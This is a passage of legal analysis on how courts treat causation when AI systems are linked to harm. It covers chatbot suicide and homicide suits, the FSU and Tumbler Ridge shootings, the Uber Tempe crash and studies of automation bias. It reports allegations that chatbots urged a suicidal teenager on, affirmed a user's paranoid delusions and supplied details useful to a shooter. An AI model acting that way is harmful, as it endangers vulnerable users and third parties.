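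The privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief in the case, argued that Amazon's extensive customer data gives it more insight into how customers will use its products. That argument is stronger against a chatbot company, because users often tell a chatbot outright what they intend to do, while a shopping history may only hint at it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out what Megan Garcia alleged about the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. He started using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023, when he was 14. Within a couple of months he had allegedly become addicted, withdrawn from his family and left his basketball team, and his schoolwork had suffered. One character presented itself as a licensed therapist, but he talked mostly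 to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one.

His parents took him to a real therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what she would say if he could come home to her right away. She urged him to come. He took his own life moments later.

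If Garcia had proved all this, her best answer to the traditional rule would have been that the app made her son ill, as the accident made Corr ill. The therapist's evidence would have helped both sides. Her son was diagnosed after he started using the app, which supports her account, but the therapist had attributed his problems to something else. The companies could also have argued that "coming home" sounded like part of the story he and the character were telling. But his last question was far more alarming in light of an earlier message, in which he told the same character that his world was cruel, that he was meaningless in it, and that he would keep living in order to get back to her.

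The May 2025 order decided much less than this. Judge Conway found a duty of care plausible but did not settle whether this particular death was foreseeable. She also treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That reasoning connects the design to the conversations, but Garcia would still have had to show that the conversations led to the death.

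The judge let the wrongful death claim proceed but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The suicide therefore did not automatically end the case. But nobody had yet presented evidence on whether Sewell would have lived without the app, or whether his own act superseded the companies' conduct.

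No court will answer those questions in *Garcia* unless the case reopens. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas. Later claimants can therefore use *Garcia* on duty and on whether a chatbot is a product, but it contains no finding that a chatbot caused a death.

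### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegations that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations or flagged them for a person to review. They say the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

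OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the conversations shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it. OpenAI also pleaded, TechSpot reports, that his misuse of ChatGPT had "caused or contributed to" the harm, and that he had broken its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists comparative fault among the other defences and notes that OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot compare the two accounts.

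These arguments belong to different doctrines, which require different proof and have different results.

| OpenAI's argument | Doctrine | What someone must prove | Result if OpenAI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT | No factual cause | His parents must prove that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had been properly designed | The claim fails |
| His own conduct was the "proximate" cause | Superseding cause | OpenAI must prove that his act was outside the risks it should have guarded against | The claim fails |
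| He used ChatGPT in ways that the terms prohibit | Product misuse | OpenAI must prove that the use was too extraordinary to foresee | The claim fails if the misuse was the sole cause |
| He disregarded the warnings and the referrals to help | Comparative fault | OpenAI must prove that he took less care than one could expect of a 16-year-old in his position | The damages fall |

The argument about factual cause is OpenAI's strongest, because Adam Raine's parents have the burden of proof. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company doubts whether anyone can attribute a "cause" to the death. But a history of suicidal thoughts does not prove that he would have died that April anyway. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 13.2 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2022, when about 49,000 people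 died by suicide, or roughly one death for every 270 adults who considered it. His history alone is therefore a poor explanation of his death, although these figures cannot establish what would have happened in his case.

The referrals also matter to factual cause, but how much depends on what ChatGPT should have done differently. If Adam's parents argued only that it should have recommended a crisis line more often, OpenAI could reply that another referral would have made no difference after more than 100 had failed. But his parents also say that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations or alerted a person. OpenAI apparently tried neither with Adam, so his response to the referrals is weak evidence of how he would have responded to either.

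*Tate* is an obstacle for Adam's parents on superseding cause. If the judge applies its rule for careless defendants, they must prove that ChatGPT caused an illness that left Adam unable to control the impulse to kill himself, and his earlier history makes that harder. Their better argument is that suicide was the very risk a careful company would have guarded against, as in *Reeves*. California courts have accepted similar arguments against hospitals, but extending them to a software company would be new, and OpenAI will cite *Nally* against it. Courts have also not settled whether *Tate* restricts a strict liability claim, which does not depend on carelessness.

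Claimants in the related suits have tried another argument, citing section 401 of California's Penal Code in a memorandum filed with the state's Superior Court. That section makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. It helps the claimants because, under it, a person's final choice does not always relieve everyone else of responsibility. But they would have to prove a deliberate wrong, and it is doubtful that a company deliberately encourages something merely because its software does.

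### Misuse and the terms of service

Under California's standard instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can at most reduce the damages. According to JURIST, OpenAI revealed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide with it each week. That is only 0.15% of users, but a company can hardly call a use extraordinary when more than a million people do it every week. OpenAI published the figure six months after Adam's death, so his parents would need to show that the company knew, or should have known, something similar earlier.

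The terms of service raise the same difficulty. A company that forbids users to ask about suicide has plainly foreseen that some of them will. The ban might still help the company if the system enforced it, for example by closing the conversation. If ChatGPT instead kept answering for months, a jury could conclude that the ban was a formality.

OpenAI also relies on a term against treating the output as a user's only source of truth or factual information. That term would be relevant if Adam had relied on a mistaken fact. His parents' main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged him, and checking its answers against another source would not have addressed that. The terms also bind a 16-year-old less firmly than an adult, since California lets minors cancel most contracts.

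A breach of the terms is better evidence of comparative fault, because it may show that the user ignored a rule meant to protect him. But courts disagree about blaming a suicidal person for his own death. The House of Lords reduced the damages in *Reeves*, while in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988) New Jersey's highest court refused to let a hospital blame a patient for self-harm that the hospital was supposed to prevent.

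### Why earlier suicidal thoughts help both sides

A user's earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence that he might have died even without the chatbot, which weakens the case for factual cause. If the system recorded those thoughts, they are also evidence that the company could have foreseen his death. His family has to prove both factual cause and foreseeability, so stronger evidence of foreseeability does not make up for weaker evidence of factual cause.

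In *Raine*, the evidence for both has the same source. OpenAI's account of Adam's history relies on what he told ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot use it without admitting that its system received the information. Likewise, if ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, it detected signs of danger more than 100 times. OpenAI can reply that no employee read the messages, but that reply is weak if a reasonable company would have arranged for somebody to read them.

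The timing of each message matters because OpenAI had months to respond if Adam disclosed his history in his first week, but only hours if he did so on his last evening. A history he never mentioned in his messages would weaken his parents' case on factual cause without helping them on foreseeability, so the most useful evidence for OpenAI is what he told only his friends or his doctor.

In another suit, Tech Justice Law (2026) represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. It says that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI has no obvious alternative explanation for his death, but his family must prove foreseeability from what he told ChatGPT in his last weeks. They allege that he asked it in late March whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation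 nor alerted emergency services, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### Where the San Francisco suits stand

As of early December 2026, it appears that no court had ruled on causation in the suits against OpenAI and that no trial date had been set. At a July 2026 hearing in the coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, lawyers expected the roughly two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more and the litigation to last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the parties were disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, Focal News reports.

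Coordination will help less with causation than with other issues. The claimants stress in their memorandum that the cases involve the same version of the same product, so one ruling could decide whether the design was defective. But each user had a different history and different conversations, so each family will have to prove causation separately unless the cases settle.

### The packet the customer ignored

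The pharmacy customer did not intend to bleed. She was careless at most in ignoring the packet's warning, and doing so was a foreseeable response to the assistant's wrong answer, so it would not be a superseding cause.

Her carelessness would normally reduce her damages (step seven). In a few states, including Alabama and Virginia, any carelessness by the claimant can still defeat a negligence claim entirely, but that rule concerns fault, not causation.

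The chain would have a stronger case if she had known the answer was wrong. Suppose she read the packet, called her doctor, learned that the combination was dangerous, and took the tablet anyway because her back hurt. A court could call that decision a superseding cause. It could also reject her claim at step one, because if she no longer believed the assistant, the right answer probably would not have stopped her either.

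## When a third person commits a crime after using the system

Sometimes a person acts on a chatbot's answer and deliberately hurts somebody else. A deliberate crime is the kind of act most likely to count as a superseding cause, because the criminal chose to do harm and people may ordinarily assume that others will obey the law.

In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway carelessly spilled petrol in a street, and a man struck a match that caused an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway would be liable if he had only been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

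Modern courts look more at why the defendant's conduct was careless. Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. Under section 34, the defendant remains liable if the crime was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a street door without a working lock cannot escape liability by blaming the intruder who attacks a tenant, because locks exist to keep intruders out. If he leaves ice on the steps and a passing thief robs a tenant who has slipped, he is liable for the fall but probably not for the robbery.

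The result for an AI company therefore depends on which precaution it neglected. If it failed to test its chatbot's medical advice, murder is not one of the risks that testing would have guarded against. Murder is the most obvious risk of letting a chatbot encourage users who describe violent plans, though the plaintiff would still have to prove that the company owed the victim a duty and that its negligence was a factual cause of the death.

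### Duty and causation are separate

In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence claims in these suits to depend on causation. But many crime victims lose before a court reaches causation, because the defendant owed them no duty of care. American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The main exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The rule also does not protect a defendant who helped create the danger, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021).

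The two sides therefore describe the same conversations differently. OpenAI says the victims want to hold it responsible for failing to report a dangerous stranger, while the victims say its product made him more dangerous. If the judge accepts OpenAI's description, the suit may end with a ruling that the company had no duty to call the police, without any evidence about causation or a decision on whether a call would have prevented the crime.

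### The precedents each side uses

Victims who say that a company should have warned someone rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police briefly detained the student, then released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. People may tell a chatbot the same things they would tell a therapist, but the company that makes it has not agreed to treat them.

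*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is more useful to victims who say the system contributed to the danger. A Los Angeles radio station with many teenage listeners offered cash to the first person to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, and one forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had foreseeably encouraged reckless driving. A chatbot resembles the station if it urges a user on, but not if it only answers his questions. The teenagers did not mean to hurt anyone, so the case does not settle whether the station would have been liable if a listener had committed murder.

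In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had followed a publisher's manual for hit men when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar a claim that the publisher had aided and abetted the murders. However, the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book and that it had assisted this killer. An AI company is unlikely to make such concessions. It would instead cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a nightclub attack merely because the Islamic State used their platforms. A chatbot's tailored answers are closer to assistance than hosting is, but the victim must still prove that the company knew enough about the crime.

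The leading English case is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Young offenders escaped from an island at night while the officers supervising them slept, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty, because the officers had control of the boys and stealing a nearby boat was an obvious way to escape. Lord Reid added that another person's act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "very likely" to happen, which is harder to prove than foreseeability. An AI company can close a user's account but cannot detain him, so the comparison is weak unless the account gave him something he needed for the crime.

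### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had allegedly spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him through his car's vents. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a San Francisco state court that December. Eighteen days later Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court.

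Each estate must prove that the death would not have happened if ChatGPT had been properly designed. The bank itself describes Soelberg as already unstable, so OpenAI can argue that his illness would have led to the deaths anyway. The rest of the causal chain differs for the mother and the son.

In the mother's case, the intervening act is someone else's crime. OpenAI has no obvious way to blame her, since she never used ChatGPT, accepted no terms of service and ignored no warning. She also did not have to be a customer, because the California Supreme Court held in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that bystanders can sue over a defective product. The court suggested that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect what they buy. The bank's best answer to a superseding cause defense is that people with paranoid delusions sometimes attack their supposed persecutors,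 so a killing is one of the risks that made it careless to confirm the delusions.

The bank's evidence is incomplete. Collins and colleagues report that the publicly available chats include no specific conversation about killing her, and the bank says OpenAI declined to provide the full history. Without a threat, it is hard to argue that OpenAI should have warned her, but the claim that its product strengthened a delusion about her does not depend on one.

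The son's chain of causation is longer because he killed his mother before he killed himself. If he killed himself out of horror at the murder, his estate must rely on that murder as a link in its own claim. The estate also faces the *Tate* rule on suicide. His psychosis may help it prove an uncontrollable impulse, but *Tate* also requires that OpenAI's carelessness caused the mental illness, and he may have been ill before he used the system.

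Some courts also refuse to compensate people for the consequences of their own serious crimes. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman killed her mother during a psychotic episode after a hospital trust negligently failed to return her to hospital. The UK Supreme Court rejected her claim against the trust because she bore some criminal responsibility for the killing. Soelberg's estate could reply that it seeks damages for his death, not for the consequences of killing his mother, and that no court has found him responsible. His claim is still weaker than his mother's, though both rest on the same conversations.

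OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's suit because the mother's was already pending in state court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A federal court may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and he doubted the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

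One of his reasons still bears on causation. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his view that the risk OpenAI knew about "may not be the same" for the user's violence towards Adams as for his violence towards himself. This fits the risk standard, because evidence that OpenAI knew some users might harm themselves does not prove that it knew they might harm others. Adams's blamelessness helps her estate, but the estate may have less evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, since this was the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide.

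### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died, sued OpenAI and the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, in a Florida federal court in May 2026. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT explained to Ikner how to use his stepmother's guns, told him when the student union was busiest, and discussed how many victims would attract national news coverage. ChatGPT allegedly never sent the conversations to a person for review. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

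A court needs to ask, for each allegation separately, whether the injury would have happened without the alleged conduct. Joshi says that ChatGPT taught Ikner to operate a shotgun, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and that he switched to a handgun. The shotgun instructions are therefore unlikely to have caused her husband's death.

ChatGPT's answer about busy hours might have affected whether Chabba was shot, even if refusing to answer would not have prevented the shooting. ChatGPT allegedly said that the student union was busiest between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. Ikner arrived at a campus car park at about 11:00 and began his attack at about 11:57. Chabba worked for a catering company and was visiting the campus, so an attack at another hour might have missed him. But a student could easily learn without a chatbot that a student union is busy at lunchtime. OpenAI makes this kind of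 argument, saying that ChatGPT gave information available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*.

Joshi also alleges that the system encouraged Ikner, but most of the answers she quotes supply information. A federal judge deciding a motion to dismiss need not accept conclusions that her factual allegations do not support. Her claim about human review does not have this problem. Ikner had allegedly discussed loneliness, suicide, guns and school shootings over several months, but he did not ask what would follow a shooting at his own university until the day of the attack. A reviewer who saw that question might have had too little time to act, so Joshi needs to show that the earlier conversations already justified a call to the police.

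In September 2026 OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida law gives OpenAI some support. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to impose the *Tarasoff* duty even on a psychiatrist.

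*Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997) is a better precedent for Joshi. Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop that sells a gun to a buyer it knows is drunk can be liable to the person he shoots. The buyer's crime does not relieve the shop of liability, because the risk that he will shoot someone is the reason not to sell him the gun. Joshi would have to persuade the court that giving answers to a dangerous person can be as dangerous as selling him a gun, and that ChatGPT's record of what Ikner wrote is comparable to a shop assistant's knowledge of a buyer. As of early December 2026, the judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

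### When the company had already flagged the attacker

OpenAI had noticed the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the attack. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025 and that the company closed it without telling the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

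Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, and 30 more people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision.

OpenAI's knowledge helps the victims most in showing that the shooting was foreseeable. If its own staff debated whether to call the police about a user who discussed gun violence, the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a shooting. The debate would also weaken any argument that the user's crime was a superseding cause.

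Knowledge does not by itself create a duty. In a motion that became public in December, OpenAI denied having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The victims could argue that OpenAI took on a duty by starting to review threats. But a company that starts to protect people is generally liable for doing it badly only if it increased the danger or someone relied on its protection. The people of Tumbler Ridge did not know about the review, so they could not have relied on it.

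OpenAI can also object that a duty to report would flood the police with false alarms. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million users is planning a killing, and that a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. (Apart from the number of users, these figures are invented.) The filter would flag 792 dangerous users and about 800,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be dangerous. This is a good argument against automatic reports, but it is much weaker once trained staff have read the conversations and discussed calling the police about a particular person.

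Knowledge also does not prove factual cause. Eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, and the victims must show what the police would have done with a report. In *Tarasoff*, the police had the killer in custody and released him. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize weapons from a dangerous person, but that would have helped only if it had kept the shooter from the guns she used in February.

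OpenAI's other evidence helps to rebut the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but it does little to answer the claim that the company should have called the police in June 2025. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's own count of ChatGPT's responses to her, which includes over 1,800 refusals and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. OpenAI adds that she complained about the newer version and said she would use another AI model, after which her use fell by more than 90%.

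OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia, as Proctor reports in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A court there would probably consider *Rankin's Garage v J.J.* (2018), in which a teenager took an unlocked car from a garage and crashed it, badly injuring his friend. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owed the friend no duty, because the evidence showed that theft was foreseeable but didn't show that injury was. A flag for gun violence is the kind of evidence of foreseeable injury that was missing in *Rankin*.

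If only companies that monitor their users could be liable, companies would have a reason to stop monitoring. A court should therefore also ask what a reasonable company would have noticed. This matters in the Florida case because, allegedly, nobody at OpenAI reviewed Ikner's conversations.

### Facts, encouragement and delusions

Suppose a man secretly gives ibuprofen to his wife, who takes warfarin, and she bleeds. The pharmacy chain's liability for his crime depends on what its AI assistant had told him.

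| What the assistant did | Would she have bled anyway? | Is his crime a superseding cause? |
|---|---|---|
| It correctly told him that the drugs are dangerous together | Probably, because the packet carries the same warning | Probably, unless he had revealed his purpose |
| It encouraged him after he said he wanted to hurt her | Less likely if he was still undecided | Probably not, because this harm is what made the encouragement careless |
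| It confirmed his delusion that she was poisoning him | That depends on how ill he already was | Probably not, because violence is a known danger of such delusions |

If the assistant only supplied facts, the wife's claim will usually fail before the court considers causation, because giving the answer was not careless unless the man had revealed why he was asking. The same answer would have protected the customer in the original example, and refusing to explain drug interactions would endanger far more people than it would protect.

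Encouragement is harder for the chain to defend, because no customer needs it for an innocent purpose. The wife must still prove that her husband would have given up without it. Messages in which he hesitated would help her, while evidence that he had already bought the tablets and chosen the day would help the chain.

A delusion makes the user's choice to commit a crime less free, which weakens the main reason for treating the crime as a superseding cause. But the delusion often makes factual cause harder to prove, because someone who is already ill may develop the same belief without a chatbot.

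Factual cause is easier to prove when the user uses the output itself to harm the victim. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a suit in which a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She says he could not have produced such documents in that volume or at that speed without it. If she proves this, OpenAI cannot defeat her claim merely by showing that he was already obsessed with her.

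## Step five: when a person was supposed to catch the error

Many companies rely on a human supervisor, such as the pharmacist who receives the assistant's alerts, to catch their AI system's errors. If that person misses one, the company may argue that the lapse was the real cause of the injury. This seldom works as a complete defence, because the company added the person knowing the system would make errors, and people who watch machines predictably miss some.

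### When a supervisor's mistake relieves the company

Under section 452 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's older summary of tort law, a third person's failure to prevent a harm threatened by the defendant's negligence is normally not a superseding cause. It is a superseding cause only if the whole responsibility for preventing the harm has passed to the third person.

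The California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), where a doctor had carelessly prescribed an antibiotic to a woman who died of a blood disorder. The court held that the doctor's negligence did not relieve the manufacturer of liability, because the company had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors would foreseeably discount the printed warnings. A developer that advertises its program as better than a specialist would face the same problem if a doctor trusted the program too much.

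The company has a better argument when a supervisor learns of a specific defect and does nothing. In *Balido v. Improved Machinery* (1972), a manufacturer had told a factory owner that its press lacked safety devices and offered to sell them. The owner did not buy them, and the press crushed a worker's hand. A California appeals court still let a jury decide whether the owner's inaction was a superseding cause.

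The company's argument is also stronger if the supervisor creates a new danger. In the English case *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a careless driver overturned his car in a tunnel. A police inspector forgot to close the tunnel and then sent two officers back through it against the traffic, and a car hit one of them. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector's errors relieved the driver of liability for the officer's injuries.

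A driver who floors the accelerator does more than fail to supervise. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* compares *Benavides* with the Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a house, and calls it an open question whether automation or negligent driving causes such deaths. Legally, both can be causes of the same death. Unless the supervisor's mistake is a superseding cause, it adds a second liable party without relieving the first of liability.

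### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The table follows the account in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

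| Seconds before impact | The system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
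| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the data on her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision altogether. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

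Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging app for employees, according to Fox News (2023). Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time.

The NTSB also criticised Uber. Five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. The investigators noted that this tendency grows as a system becomes more reliable.

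In a damages suit, Uber would have struggled to argue that Vasquez's inattention was a superseding cause, because it had designed the car to depend on her in an emergency. Factual cause would have been harder to prove for some of Uber's faults than for others. Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car but not prevented the collision, so Herzberg's family would have had to show that she would have survived a slower impact. A second operator might well have made Vasquez put the phone away, or might have seen Herzberg before Vasquez did. No court decided these questions, because Uber settled with the family within two weeks.

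In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Criminal liability requires more than civil liability does, so the decision not to charge Uber does not mean the company would have won a damages suit.

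### An investigator's "probable cause"

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

The agency's finding does not establish that Vasquez, and not Uber, was the legal cause. The agency investigates accidents to prevent others, and under its regulations it does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. A factor it calls "contributing" can still be a but-for cause. Federal law also bars using any part of its report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident, but a claimant can obtain the car's logs and video and have her own experts analyse them.

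### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, help show whether a supervisor's lapse was foreseeable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the experiment does not show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

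*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. In another 29, right advice led them to correct a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with right advice, so the rate among those with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent.

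The best evidence for the pharmacy example is *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Thirty pharmacists checked pictures of filled prescriptions, 100 with AI advice and 100 without. On their own, they caught 81.2% of the wrongly filled ones. When the AI correctly told them to reject a prescription, they caught 96.1% if the display showed how confident the AI was and 91.8% if it did not. Even in a quiet experiment, they overlooked or overrode about 4% of correct warnings with the confidence display and 8% without it.

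When the AI wrongly approved a prescription, the pharmacists caught 25 of 30 errors (83.3%) with the confidence display and 23 of 30 (76.7%) without it. Each pharmacist saw only two such prescriptions, so the difference could easily be chance.

People can also trust AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, but both groups more often rejected correct advice.

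Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The system's layout also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

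The rates vary too much for a deployer to assume that any of them applies to its own staff, but they make it hard to argue that a lapse was unforeseeable. The EU's AI Act also mentions automation bias in its article on human oversight.

### Is the doctor a learned intermediary?

In American drug law, a manufacturer normally fulfils its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. Courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary" because she understands the drug, knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If the warning was adequate and she ignored it, the patient cannot hold the manufacturer liable for failing to warn.

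If the warning was inadequate, the patient must still prove that a better one would have made a difference, usually by changing the doctor's decision. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), the California Supreme Court also allowed a patient to prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

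Developers of clinical AI will probably claim the same protection. The doctrine suits a program that marks a possible tumour on a scan, because the doctor can examine the same scan, but it suits one that turns hundreds of measurements into a risk score much less well, because she cannot redo the calculation. A drug label describes general risks and leaves the doctor to judge the individual patient, whereas the program's output is itself a judgment about that patient.

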